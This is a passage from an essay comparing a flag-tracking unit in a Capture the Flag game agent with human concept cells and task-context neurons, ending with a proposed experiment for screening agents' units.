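Sceptics can reply that the agent had something close to a label, since its reward could include a pulse when a teammate picked up the flag, and the display may have indicated the rest. But people also have a lot of help learning about Jennifer Aniston, such as hearing her name while they look at her face and reading captions under her photograph. If such help disqualified the agent's unit, it would also disqualify most concept cells. The objection is stronger against the claim that the agent discovered the fact without guidance than against the claim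 that its unit resembles a concept cell.

Supporters can also point out that the standard for concept cells is not always strict. Most of the selective neurons in the sleep study did not respond to the written name, yet many researchers would still call some of them concept cells, so excluding the flag unit only because nobody has tested it with words would be inconsistent. However, the neurons that did not respond to names usually had to distinguish one item from dozens of others, and many also responded to several different pictures of it, while the flag unit has passed neither test.

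### The case against the analogy

Several features that make a cell "explicit" are easy to build into a machine that has no concepts. A car's low-fuel light is on if and only if the tank is nearly empty. It works on every road and when nobody can see the fuel, and it affects what the driver does. Even a light that combined two sensors, and so responded to different evidence for the same fact, would have little in common with the Aniston neuron.

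Concept cells are distinctive in how they fit into a large system of knowledge. Different neurons respond to different people, a name can activate the same neuron as a face, and a neuron can acquire a new association. The published analysis of the Capture the Flag agent does not test any of these properties. The display may also have shown the flag's status directly.

Unlike the fuel light, which an engineer designed, the agent's unit developed through learning from pixels. This difference makes the unit more interesting as evidence about how networks learn, but it doesn't show that the unit represents anything more than the light does. An engineer could copy the trained network's weights by hand, and the copy would respond in exactly the same way.

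Nobody has tested whether the flag unit responds to the symbol alone, or to a new kind of flag after a few examples, so it might do either. Sceptics can accept this and still object to the comparison, since anyone who claims that two things are alike has to provide the evidence. On the present evidence, the flag unit, like a concept cell, is highly informative on its own, but there is almost no direct evidence that it represents a concept in the way those cells do.

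Jaderberg and colleagues wrote only that the unit was "reminiscent" of concept cells. That wording is reasonable for a similarity in selectivity, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the agent has a store of concepts like a person's.

### Neurons for task context as an alternative

Human neurons that track the current task may be a better counterpart to the flag unit. In the experiment by Courellis and colleagues, the hidden rule lasted for many trials and affected every response, whichever picture was on the screen. Flag status can also last for many steps, and it affects whether the agent should attack, defend or follow its teammate, whatever room the agent is in.

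This comparison also fits the kind of fact involved, since a context can be true or false at a given moment and someone can be wrong about it, as patients were on the first trial after the rule changed. Concept cells don't represent this kind of fact in the same way. The virtual hunt in Chericoni and colleagues' study is another partial match, because people had to keep track of a predator and prey that moved independently of them.

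The way the information is encoded matches less well, because the evidence for the hidden rule came from the combined activity of many hippocampal neurons, whereas the flag unit separates true from false almost by itself. The flag unit represents the kind of information that context neurons do but, like a concept cell, represents it clearly on its own.

Some single neurons in patients respond to the current instruction, so the difference between one clear unit in the agent and a population code in the brain may not be absolute. Researchers have also recorded too few neurons at a time to rule out a rare, highly selective neuron for the hidden rule. If one hippocampal neuron in 10,000 were as selective as the flag unit, a recording of 500 neurons would have about a 5 percent chance of including one. The difference could therefore partly reflect how many units or neurons researchers were able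 to examine in each case.

Neurons outside the medial temporal lobe may also be relevant. Cross et al. and Suhaimi et al. both found their closest matches in the parietal cortex, which connects what an animal sees with what it does. An agent trained to act may have more in common with this region than with the medial temporal lobe, which people need to form memories. But neither study tested a fact about another player, so the parietal cortex is still only a candidate counterpart that needs further recordings.

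### A screening experiment for agents

Researchers could test the analogy directly by examining an agent the way they examine patients. They could run a small version of this test on the existing Capture the Flag agent, which trained in teams of two but also plays in teams of up to four. They would give it three teammates and check whether the flag unit responds equally whichever teammate carries the flag. A full screening would need more distinct people, places and things than the game contains.

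A better agent would have learned a game with many more individuals, places and objects, for example 60 teammates who look different and have different habits, 20 landmarks and 20 kinds of object. The differences have to matter, so that an agent makes better decisions if it can tell, say, a teammate who usually attacks from one who usually guards the base. Each teammate would also have an icon that appears on the display when that teammate does something important out of sight.

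#### Screening

After training, the researcher would freeze the weights and show the agent each of the 100 items six times, for one second each time. Apart from its random draws, a trained network always responds the same way to the same image from the same memory state, so each showing should start from a different saved moment of play. A unit would count as responsive if its average activation rose or fell by more than five standard deviations from its level before the item appeared, since a fall can carry information as well as a rise.

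With 500 units and 100 items, a researcher would test 50,000 combinations. The researcher should therefore confirm each response by showing the item again, and should also run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy matters because Lin and colleagues found many apparent time cells in untrained networks.

Researchers could also use the agent to check the methods they use in patients. They could draw 42 units and 88 items at random, estimate how many items each unit responds to using the method of Waydo and colleagues, and compare the estimate with the true number for the whole network. Repeating this many times would show how far estimates from small samples can be from the true number, at least in a network whose units behave like the agent's.

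#### New views and symbols

For each item that activated a unit, the researcher would prepare several new views with different angles, distances and lighting. A unit would pass if it separated these views from views of the other items better than it separated 99 random sets of the same size. Leaving out the original view would avoid the slight bias in the 2005 test.

The icons would then replace names. The agent would see a teammate with the display covered, the icon with no teammate in view, and one teammate together with another's icon. The last case would show whether the unit responds to the appearance or the symbol when they conflict. Another test would add a new player who wore a familiar teammate's colours but had different habits. A unit tuned to colours would keep responding, whereas one tuned to the teammate might stop once the agent had watched the new player play.

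#### New pairings and recall

Before the agent could be tested on new associations, it would have to be trained to form them. During training, each game would pair teammates with landmarks at random, and the agent would earn reward by going to the landmark where the right teammate was waiting. During the test, the weights would stay fixed, so the agent would have to hold any new association in its recurrent state or external memory. Patients' brains may store a new pair differently, but the agent would learn it from a similarly small number of examples.

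The researcher would measure how a unit that responds to a teammate reacted to the landmark alone, before and after the agent first chose correctly. A new response to the landmark would be the first evidence that the agent's units can acquire associations as concept cells do. To check whether familiarity alone increased the response, the researcher would also test a control pair whose members the agent saw just as often, but never together.

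The same game could test recall. After the pairing, the screen would briefly show only the teammate's icon, then an empty room, and the agent would have to wait before setting off. If the teammate's unit stayed active during the delay, this might only be short-term memory. Stronger evidence of recall would be if the unit stopped being active, then became active again just before the agent turned towards the landmark, without any change on the screen. The researcher could then replace the unit's activation with its value for a different teammate to see whether the agent went to that teammate's landmark instead.

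If the experiment found many units that responded to one or a few items across views and icons, and some of them acquired new pairings, the evidence for concept cells in the agent would be much stronger than the flag unit provides. If the only selective units responded to facts such as who held the flag, task context would be the better comparison. If the agent recognised every teammate and learned every pair although no single unit was selective for any of them, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with larger and smaller networks, because 500 units may be too few for each of 100 items to have its own.
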